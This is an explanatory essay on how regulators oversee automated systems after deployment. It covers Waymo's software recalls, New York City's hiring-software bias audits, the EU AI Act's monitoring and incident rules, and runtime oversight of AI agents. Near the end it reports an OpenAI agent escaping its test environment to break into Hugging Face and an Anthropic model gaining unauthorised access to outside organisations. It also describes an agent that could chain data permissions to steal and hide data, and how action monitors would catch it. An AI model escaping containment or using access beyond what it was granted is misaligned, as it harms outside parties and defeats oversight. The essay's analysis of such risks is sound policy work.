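Under US law, a recall starts when a manufacturer tells NHTSA that its vehicles have a safety defect. The manufacturer then has to provide a free remedy. Repairs to ordinary cars are slow because owners have to respond to a letter, and many never do. A robotaxi company owns its cars and can install new software on all of them, so it can finish the repair before it files the recall paperwork.

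Waymo did this in November 2026, after one of its cars was in a collision at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November and filed the recall on 19 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

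Waymo filed a second recall the same day because its cars sometimes entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving. It had no remedy ready for this one. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the recalls covered all 4,488 of the company's vehicles. Because the cars share their software, a fault in it, or a mistake in the repair, usually affects every car.

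A software recall can be completed without fixing the fault, because completion only means that every car has the new version. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 because its cars had driven past school buses stopped with their red lights flashing. Much of the evidence came from Austin's school district, which has cameras on its buses. Waymo said it had installed the corrected software everywhere by 17 November 2025. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the recall had worked, because a majority of the reported incidents had happened after 17 November 2025 (The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*).

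Most of the incidents could have come after the update even if it made them less frequent. Suppose the cars passed seven buses a month for three months before the update, and three a month for twelve months after it. Then 36 of the 57 incidents, or 63%, came after the update, even though the monthly rate fell by more than half. To judge the software, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped buses the cars met before and after the update, and probably only Waymo can tell it. Still, the update was supposed to solve the problem, and it plainly hasn't.

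### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo's trouble with roadworks had also continued after an earlier repair. In May 2026, its cars drove into active construction zones, and the company paused freeway rides. In June, it filed a recall report describing more than a dozen such incidents, and it resumed freeway service later in the year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

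On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and a driver's video of it spread online. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard" to the public. A DMV spokesman told KQED that the incidents had followed earlier restrictions and corrective action (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026).

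The Highway 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions. The DMV acted on repeated near misses, six days after the first of the November incidents. In the Cruise case, it had waited 22 days after a severe injury. The comparison is a little unfair, since this time the DMV knew from the start what had happened, had dealt with the same fault in May, and could take a smaller step. State rules would have allowed it to suspend every car under an open recall, which soon meant the whole fleet, but it let Waymo's service on city streets continue. Waymo can still test on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel, so on those roads it is back at the first permit stage.

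The DMV has no authority outside California. Waymo chose to stop freeway rides in Phoenix, Austin and Miami as well, and it could restart them if it wanted. NHTSA can press for a recall in those cities, but Waymo has no federal permit that the agency could suspend.

To resume driving on freeways, Waymo must convince the DMV that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The DMV hasn't said how much evidence would be enough. A numerical standard would help, because the company has already returned to freeways once based on a repair that failed. If test cars met 300 lane closures and handled all of them correctly, the DMV could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about 1%. It might reasonably require a much lower failure rate at freeway speeds, with people working in the road.

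### What the crash record can show

Waymo usually answers its critics by citing its overall safety record, which is good. The company says its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer serious ones. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers, explains the method. It compares the crashes Waymo reported to NHTSA with human crash rates on similar roads in the same cities. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). For crashes that set off an airbag, the reduction was 91% (76% to 98%).

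Insurance claims support the same conclusion and show that such percentages can be based on very few events. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, counted liability claims over 25.3 million miles.

| Type of claim | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 78 | 9 | 88% | 78% to 95% |
| Bodily injury | 26 | 2 | 92% | 72% to 99% |

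The intervals come from a simple calculation that treats the claims as independent random events and the human figures as exact. Even the smallest improvement in each range is large. Waymo was involved in both studies, but differences this large would be hard to attribute to the choice of method.

Deaths are too rare for 56.7 million miles to show that a fleet's death rate is below average. About 1.26 Americans die in road crashes per 100 million miles driven. Over 56.7 million miles, a fleet with that death rate would have 0.7 deaths on average and about a 49% chance of having none. Showing with 95% confidence that a fleet's rate is below average takes about 240 million miles with no deaths, or about 375 million with one.

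A fleet of several thousand robotaxis can drive that far, so the question may be answerable. But the national average includes drunk drivers, old cars and fast rural roads. If the right comparison for a modern car on city streets is half the national rate, the required miles double. Waymo also keeps changing its software, so miles driven on older versions count for less.

The crash record provides even less information about the faults that got Waymo into trouble in 2026. The data in Kusano and colleagues' study end in January 2025, ten months before Waymo opened freeway rides to the public. No car hit anything in the closed lanes, so those incidents would not have raised the crash rate even if the study had covered them. If the DMV had watched only the crash rate, it would have had no reason to act until a car hit someone.

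## New York City's annual audit of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use software to screen job candidates to have that software audited for bias every year. The city enacted the law in 2021, and it took effect in July 2023 after two delays. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The annual audits are in principle a slow form of continuous evaluation, but few employers have published one, and nobody knows how many were required to.

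### What the law requires

The law covers tools that use machine learning, statistics or similar methods to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. A tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way (DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026)). For example, the law covers a résumé tool if its score counts for 60% of a decision and an interview for 40%, but not if the employer swaps those weights. Two employers can therefore use the same software, with only one of them needing an audit.

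An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor, with no financial stake in the employer or the result, has tested it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the latest audit on its website. It must also tell candidates that a tool will assess them and which characteristics the tool looks at. Candidates can ask for a different kind of assessment, but the employer has to provide one only if another law requires it, for example because of a disability.

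The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but the law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one job advert or one candidate. If each tool counts as one violation, the maximum is $547,500 a year per tool. Candidates can't sue under the law.

Most employers lease their hiring tools, and the law places no duties on the companies that build them, so the auditor may struggle to see the model or its training data. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules leave the auditor to work out how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

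### The impact ratio

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. Suppose a tool screens 200 men and 200 women, and passes 90 of the men (45%) and 60 of the women (30%). The auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate, so the men's ratio is 1 and the women's is 0.30 / 0.45 = 0.67. The auditor repeats this for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations of sex and race.

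Federal regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method may be discriminatory, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The tool in the example would have to pass 12 more women to reach 0.8. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.67, or even 0.2, has complied and can go on using the tool. The law requires an employer to stop using a tool only when its last audit is more than a year old.

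A good ratio can also mislead. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) criticise the audits for using measures that don't match how employers use the tools. For a tool that gives scores, for instance, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median. Say 550 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women do, giving a ratio of 0.82. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, the top 100 candidates will include about 63 men and 37 women. An employer that interviews only those 100 has a ratio of about 0.6, which the audit doesn't have to mention.

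Many applicants don't state their sex or race, and auditors leave them out of the calculation. Suppose a tool passes 180 of 400 men and 150 of 400 women, so that the women's pass rate is 0.83 times the men's, and another 200 applicants left the question blank. If those 200 were 100 men, of whom 50 passed, and 100 women, of whom 20 passed, the true ratio is 0.74. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for such missing data, they found that the audited tools' ratios could often fall below 0.8.

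Auditors may also omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This makes statistical sense, because in a group of 15 applicants, the difference between a 30% and a 45% selection rate is about two people. But the groups left out are mostly Indigenous, and an employer could repeat the audit for years without learning how its tool treats them.

### How many employers have published

For Wright and colleagues' study, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each, looking for audits and notices as a determined job seeker might. The researchers drew the employers at random from a list made up mostly of firms that had hired Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for shops or warehouses.

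| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had done both. The students didn't apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers send only to applicants. The researchers also emailed the employers and received 26 replies, which revealed two audits the searches had missed. Of the employers that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

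Gerchick and colleagues found more audits, but not many, in a longer search that took hundreds of hours. By early November 2024, they had found 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. More than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, but the law doesn't cover software that merely stores applications or schedules interviews, so a company without an audit isn't necessarily breaking the law.

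### The Comptroller's audit

The New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local agencies, examined how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The auditors interviewed officials, read the agency's procedures, rechecked some of its work and tested its complaint system.

The Comptroller's auditors rechecked 32 companies whose published audits the agency had already reviewed. The agency had found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper. These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who did them, the data and methods, and how the companies had published the results (Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The agency hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology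 office. The 17 violations are unproven, and some companies may account for several.

All 32 companies came from lists of employers already known to have published audits, which researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. The agency therefore could not have found an employer that had not published one.

To test the complaint route, the auditors called 311, the city's information line, with invented complaints about hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the agency. 311 advised one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. A software vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports 12 test calls, and two real complaints in two years. Twelve calls is a small sample, but if nine of them failed to reach the agency, the true failure rate is very probably above 40%.

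The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm advises employers on bias audits. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office, check that employers renew their audits each year and ask for demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations that no one reports, or to investigate all of the potential violations the auditors had found. Because the agency doesn't look for unreported violations, the small number it has found is weak evidence that employers are complying.

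### Why so few audits appear

Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and they don't have to explain the decision. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for the result. When an employer publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it is breaking the law, because it may not use such a tool, may give the tool too little weight for the law to apply, or may have sent its notices by email.

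Many of the silent employers may well be right that the law doesn't cover them. The definition is narrow, and one employer told the researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers had stopped using the tools, even though nobody was enforcing the law. But some employers told applicants that they didn't rely *solely* on such tools, which is not enough to exempt them.

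The survey doesn't show how many were right. Assuming the law covered all 14 employers that had New York jobs and had published audits, about half of the covered employers had complied if the law covered 10% of the 267 in total, but only about a tenth had if it covered 50%.

Relying on complaints is a weakness, and repairing the phone line won't do much to fix it. Even if the city lost three-quarters of all complaints, the two it received would mean that people tried to make only about eight. Candidates rejected by a résumé tool may not know that the tool exists, let alone how much weight the employer gave it. More inspections wouldn't help much either if they were as superficial as the agency's review of the 32 companies.

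Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the agency no power to investigate without a complaint, whereas the Comptroller's auditors concluded that it may do so but rarely does. The review of the 32 companies shows that the agency can at least read websites on its own initiative.

New York has no list of employers that use hiring tools, whereas California's DMV knows which companies are testing driverless cars because each needs a permit first. As far as Gerchick and colleagues knew, the city agency kept no public collection of the audits either, and some of them built a public tracker. The researchers recommend a central archive, which would have saved them most of their searching. It would also preserve old audits. Employers often overwrite these by posting the new one at the same web address, so nobody can see whether a tool has become worse. But an archive wouldn't show which employers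 had failed to file an audit. To find that out, the city would have to make employers declare whether they use a hiring tool and, if they think they are exempt, explain why.

The lack of a minimum ratio probably affects which audits the public sees. Wright and colleagues found 386 impact ratios in the published reports, and only nine were below 0.8. The tools may be that even-handed, but auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, possibly most, fall below 0.8. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. Another employer took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

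Wright and colleagues can't prove that employers are hiding bad results, but employers have a clear incentive to do so. A low ratio has no consequence under the city's law, but a rejected candidate could use it as evidence in a discrimination case, which might cost the employer far more than a city fine. If the city added a minimum ratio, employers with poor results would have even more reason to reduce the tool's weight slightly and declare themselves exempt, so the city would need to fix the coverage rule first.

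Federal policy may be weakening the outside pressure on employers. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, writes that the Trump administration is attacking the protection against "disparate impact", under which a hiring practice can be illegal because of its effects, whatever the employer intended. Burrows used to chair the federal agency that enforces this protection. If the protection weakens, employers will have less to fear from publishing a low ratio, but also less reason to fix the tool.

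Other states have adopted parts of New York City's approach without requiring an audit. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes an Illinois law, in force since January 2026, that makes it a civil rights violation to use AI in employment decisions if the effect is discriminatory. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires detailed notices. Courts there may also consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim, which gives employers a reason to test their tools but not to publish the results.

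### The agency under new leadership

Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official, took over the city agency soon after the Comptroller's report. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency now has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decision-making is among its early priorities. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how these tools affect employees, which could give the council grounds for revising the rules. In August 2026, however, Washington Legal Foundation still wrote that stricter enforcement of Local Law 144 would follow if the agency acted on the Comptroller's advice.

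With more staff, the agency could find out how many employers are failing to post audits the law requires. It could ask 100 randomly chosen employers with open New York jobs how they use hiring software. If 30 used covered tools and 25 of those had no audit, non-compliance would be widespread. If only two or three used covered tools, most employers with no audit on their websites would not need one. The agency ruled out proactive searches in its reply to the Comptroller, but that was before Levine arrived.

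## Duties after market entry in the EU AI Act

A company that sells hiring software in the EU will have to monitor the software for as long as customers use it, report serious incidents, and assess the software again after major changes. These duties go much further than an annual bias audit like New York's. They start in December 2027 at the earliest, because EU lawmakers postponed them in July 2026. The duties for companies that make the largest general-purpose AI models were not postponed. They began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

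The AI Act places most duties on providers, which develop an AI system or model and put it on the market under their own name. Deployers, such as employers that use hiring software, have fewer duties. A system counts as high-risk if it is a safety-related part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if it has a use listed in Annex III. Annex III covers eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement.

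### Monitoring a high-risk system

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Most providers of systems with an Annex III use, including hiring software, do this themselves. For most medical AI, a notified body, an independent organisation designated to check products, takes part. A hiring tool can therefore reach the market without anyone outside the company examining it, which makes the duties after market entry more important.

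The European Commission's *Article 72* page gives the current rule on post-market monitoring. The provider must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the analysis must cover how the system interacts with other AI systems. The provider describes its method in a monitoring plan, which is part of the system's technical documentation.

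The systematic data collection required by Article 72 goes further than American practice for medical AI because it should reveal a slow fall in accuracy that adverse-event reports would miss. However, the article does not specify what to measure, how often, or how large a decline requires action. A provider could compare average scores once a year and argue that this was proportionate to the risk.

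The Commission was going to prescribe a template for the monitoring plan. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, replaced this requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, so that companies can fit the monitoring to their own organisation. The guidance is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first providers need it.

Providers also depend on their customers for information about a system's results. The company that sells a hiring tool may see only the scores, while the employer knows whom it interviewed and hired. The Act requires deployers to monitor high-risk systems and inform the provider "where relevant", which leaves the two companies to settle in their contract what the employer will share.

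### Reporting serious incidents

A serious incident is a failure that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (list reproduced in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

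According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a probable link to the system, and no later than 15 days after it, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement". The first report may be incomplete.

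The provider must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. This rule would have been useful in the Cruise case, where the company held the evidence. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the report. California took 22 days to suspend Cruise, though a European authority could meet its deadline with a much milder measure.

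The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system that should reveal harmful patterns. The Commission published this draft in September 2025, after the August deadline for the final version.

Serious incidents involving hiring software may be reported late. Unlawful discrimination counts as a serious incident, but if a tool gradually passes fewer women, someone first has to notice the trend and conclude that it breaks the law. The reporting deadline starts to run only when someone becomes aware of an incident, so a provider whose figures merely look worse has a reason not to investigate too closely. The quality of incident reports will therefore depend on how well AI systems are monitored.

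### Changing a system after sale

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after sale, Article 43(4) explicitly exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

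Suppose the provider of a hiring tool writes that it will retrain the tool every three months on recent applications and release a new version only if it passes certain tests for accuracy and bias. Retraining within those limits requires no new assessment. If the provider later adds an analysis of video interviews, or offers the tool for deciding whom to dismiss, the tool probably needs a new assessment.

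The Act's approach to planned changes resembles the FDA's change plans, but the FDA reviews each plan before the maker can use it. Under the Act, a provider that assesses its own hiring tool also approves its own plan, and a vaguely worded plan could cover almost any retraining. An authority might object later, but it may never read the plan.

Medical devices face closer scrutiny because a notified body usually takes part. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues write in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (2026) that the cost of reassessment often leads makers to sell a model that never changes. In December 2025 the Commission proposed adding change plans to the device rules as well. Freyer and colleagues, whose affiliations include the device maker Philips, welcome this but point out that a plan covers only changes the maker can foresee, so it is of limited use for a model meant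 to learn continuously. They want guidance on what should trigger reassessment when a change falls outside the plan.

Drift does not trigger a new assessment, because only a substantial modification does, and that requires a change to the system itself. If a hiring tool stays the same while the applicants change, its results could become much worse without triggering a new assessment. The provider would still have to correct a tool that no longer met the requirements, but only the provider's monitoring, a complaint or an inspection would reveal the problem.

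### Who can take a system off the market

National market surveillance authorities enforce the rules for most high-risk systems. They can demand documents and, if necessary, source code, and they can order a provider to correct a system or remove it. They can also act against a system that meets every requirement but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the Act, a "withdrawal" only stops a system from reaching new customers, so an authority needs a "recall" to remove it from the offices and hospitals that already use it. A recall can mean disabling the system remotely.

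The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sole responsibility for many AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model. For example, the AI Office would supervise a hiring tool that a company built on its own model, but a national authority would supervise the same tool if another firm built it on that company's model. The AI Office can inspect premises, order access to a system, require a company to keep its data, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. If a national authority asks the AI Office to look into a company, the Office has four months to say whether it will act.

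Each of the 27 EU governments had until August 2025 to name a single point of contact for market surveillance, but only eight had told the Commission of one by March 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai.

### What applies now

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
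| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Lawmakers said they agreed to the delay because the technical standards on how providers should comply and the national authorities were not ready in time. They formally postponed only the definition of high-risk systems and the requirements for them. The articles on monitoring and incident reports have applied since August 2026, but they have no high-risk systems to cover until the definition takes effect.

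Many systems will be exempt even after that. The Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to a recital in the amending law, one sale before that date exempts a whole product line. A company that sells one copy of its hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling identical copies for years without the Act's high-risk duties, including monitoring and incident reports. The exemption ends in August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, but it has no end date for private employers.

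Exempting old products is common in product law, and it is reasonable for a lift or a pump. With AI, the exemption rewards companies for leaving a model unchanged, although an old model trained on old data is especially likely to drift. A company that finds a bias in its exempt tool might hesitate to fix it, since a large enough change would bring the tool under the Act.

### Models with systemic risk

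The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level. Article 55 then requires the provider to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure, and evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave.

Article 55 does not specify how often providers must do any of this. The details are in the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply.

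Under the Code, a company must always assess four risks before release: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other systemic risks its model might pose. For each risk, it tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable by criteria set in advance in its own safety framework. If it is not, the company must reduce the risk before release or hold the model back. The company should normally also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or it cannot find anyone qualified.

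The company explains its reasoning in a Model Report to the AI Office. The report has to state the conditions under which the company's justification for release would no longer hold. The company must repeat the full assessment and update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined that justification. The Code gives these examples:

- One of the conditions in the report has come about.
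- The model has changed materially, for example through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer.
- People are using the model, or building it into products, in materially different ways.
- This model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- New findings suggest that the earlier evaluations were wrong or out of date.

If the company is making the change itself, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. For instance, if letting a chatbot make payments would materially change the model's risks, the company must finish assessing them before it releases the feature.

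| Step | Timing under the Code |
|---|---|
| Full risk assessment | Before release, and again after a trigger |
| First Model Report | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the company supplies an interim report |
| Lighter tests | At points the company chooses, such as dates or stages of training |
| Routine update of the Model Report | At least every six months for the company's most capable models |
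| Review of the company's safety framework | At least every 12 months |

A company may skip the six-monthly update if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to one that has already passed a full assessment. The first exception is reasonable when people keep using the model in the same way. If users have moved from writing letters with it to running businesses with it, the third trigger on the list should still require an update, but only if the company notices the shift and considers it important.

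All the examples on the list depend on the company's judgement in this way, and none contains a number that the AI Office could check from outside. But unlike the rules on substantial modification, the Code covers both changes to a model and changes around it.

The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the duty to report incidents involving these models is separate from the one in Article 73. The Commission's draft guidance on incidents did not address this duty. The Code sets the same deadlines as for high-risk systems when an incident involves infrastructure, deaths or other serious harm, and adds a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights.

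### The AI Office's powers and their first use

The AI Office usually has to try milder measures before using its strongest powers. It can first demand documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether a provider complies, it may evaluate the model itself, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that reproduces the Act. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks. For these evaluations, it can appoint independent experts and require access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can then ask the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for companies that refuse access.

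A scientific panel of independent experts can also start the process by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert", which must give reasons. The panel can do this if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model not yet classified as having systemic risk should be. The AI Office may then use its powers to investigate, but it does not have to. Although officials would find an alert hard to ignore, the panel cannot open an evaluation or restrict a model by itself.

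The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that more than 30 companies received requests, but gives the date as 1 September. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other companies' models.

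Two incidents that summer made the requests more urgent. An OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office asked both companies for information after finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (full statement in Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). None of these accounts mentions a formal evaluation, fine or restriction so far.

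Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. One likely difficulty is that it excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exclusion doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase refers to deliberate trials, and nobody planned for the agent to break into Hugging Face. The Commission could argue that a company's released models carry the same risk, or that its safeguards fell short of what it had promised under the Code. If those arguments fail, the Act's duties, which begin at market entry, will not have applied to two of the most serious incidents of the year.

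The AI Office's size is another constraint. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), or roughly one for each company that received a request. They can read documents from 30 companies but could hardly run thorough tests on all those companies' models every six months. The amending law calls for "adequate resources" without giving a number.

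### How the law revises itself

The Commission can change some parts of the Act through delegated acts, including the list of high-risk uses, the contents of technical documentation and the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. Its draft takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months. This period can be extended to six months.

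The Commission must also assess each year whether the lists of high-risk uses and prohibited practices need amending, and report its findings to the Parliament and the Council. According to the European Commission's *Article 112* page, it must carry out a wider evaluation by 2 August 2028 and every four years after that, which considers, among other things, whether Annex III needs new areas.

In *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, Schrepel objects that these reviews leave the Commission, which alone can start a revision, free to do nothing. Article 112(10) lists developments in technology and risks to health or rights as grounds for changing the law, and Schrepel claims that the Commission "may" propose revisions on those grounds. The actual wording is "shall, if necessary", but Schrepel is right about the effect because the Commission decides what is necessary.

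The Commission can remove high-risk uses from Annex III as well as add them, contrary to Schrepel's further claim that it can only add them. Article 7(3), which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* reproduces in full, allows the Commission to remove a use if it no longer poses any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and removing it does not lower the overall level of protection. To add a use, the Commission must show that the use falls within one of the eight existing areas and is at least as risky as those already listed. Removing a use may well be harder in practice than adding one, because it requires evidence that there is no significant risk. Adding a dangerous use outside the eight areas is harder still, because the Commission would need a new law.

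The first major revision gives some support to both sides. The Commission proposed it in November 2025 and it took effect in July 2026, which is fast for EU legislation and much faster than the "years" Schrepel expects. The revision postponed the high-risk rules and banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Lawmakers were responding to a new harm found in use, and cited the spread of "nudification" apps since they passed the original Act. An automatic trigger probably would not have helped, because nobody would have known in 2024 to set one for those apps.

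Automatic triggers are more promising for measurable things like the threshold for systemic risk. The Act obliges providers to notify the Commission when a model crosses the threshold, but the number stays at 10^25 until the Commission changes it. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of ability every year, then after three years a model could match one that had only just crossed the threshold while using an eighth of the computing power, well below the threshold. The Commission can designate such a model individually, including after an alert from the panel, but it first has to know about the model. Lawmakers could instead require the Commission to recalculate the threshold each year and publish its reasons if it leaves the number unchanged.

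### What regulators can see of agents

AI agents pursue a goal through many steps, using tools such as browsers, email and payment systems, with little human supervision. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company's responsibilities can be identified. They conclude that the "intermittent oversight" the Act provides for does not let regulators follow what agents do or intervene when necessary.

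Their main example is a vending machine that Anthropic had its model Claude run in its office. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked. The shop did much better with a better model and a second agent as "CEO". The same system then went to the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. A report on its performance in the first office would have been little help in predicting its performance in the second.

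Several companies may each see only part of what an agent does. The model's provider sees the requests that reach its servers but may not know what happens in a customer's files, while the customer sees the files but knows little about the model. Gardhouse and colleagues think agents make these information gaps worse. Regulators know less than either company unless one of them shares what it knows. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned from a company's blog post that OpenAI's agent had broken into Hugging Face.

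Some people want the law to require a check on every important action an AI system takes. *Article 14 at runtime* (Sirkkavaara, 2026) describes an agent that has permission to read, export and delete data. Each action looks harmless in a test, but in sequence they can be used to steal data and hide the theft. Sirkkavaara, who develops a tool for this purpose, proposes that software score each action as it happens, allow or block most of them automatically, and refer the uncertain ones to a person. In a reply, Remy Wehrung asks why anyone gave the agent all three permissions, and objects that nobody regulates a bank by reviewing every keystroke. Sirkkavaara answers that banks do score every transaction and send a small fraction to staff.

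Such a system is feasible, but it produces many false alarms. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of them harmful, and the software flags one in a thousand for human review. Even if it catches nine of the ten, reviewers will see 1,000 cases a day, of which 991 are harmless. At three minutes each, that is 50 hours of work a day, and after a week many reviewers will approve almost anything. Limiting permissions first, as Wehrung advises, would reduce both the harmful actions and the number that need review.

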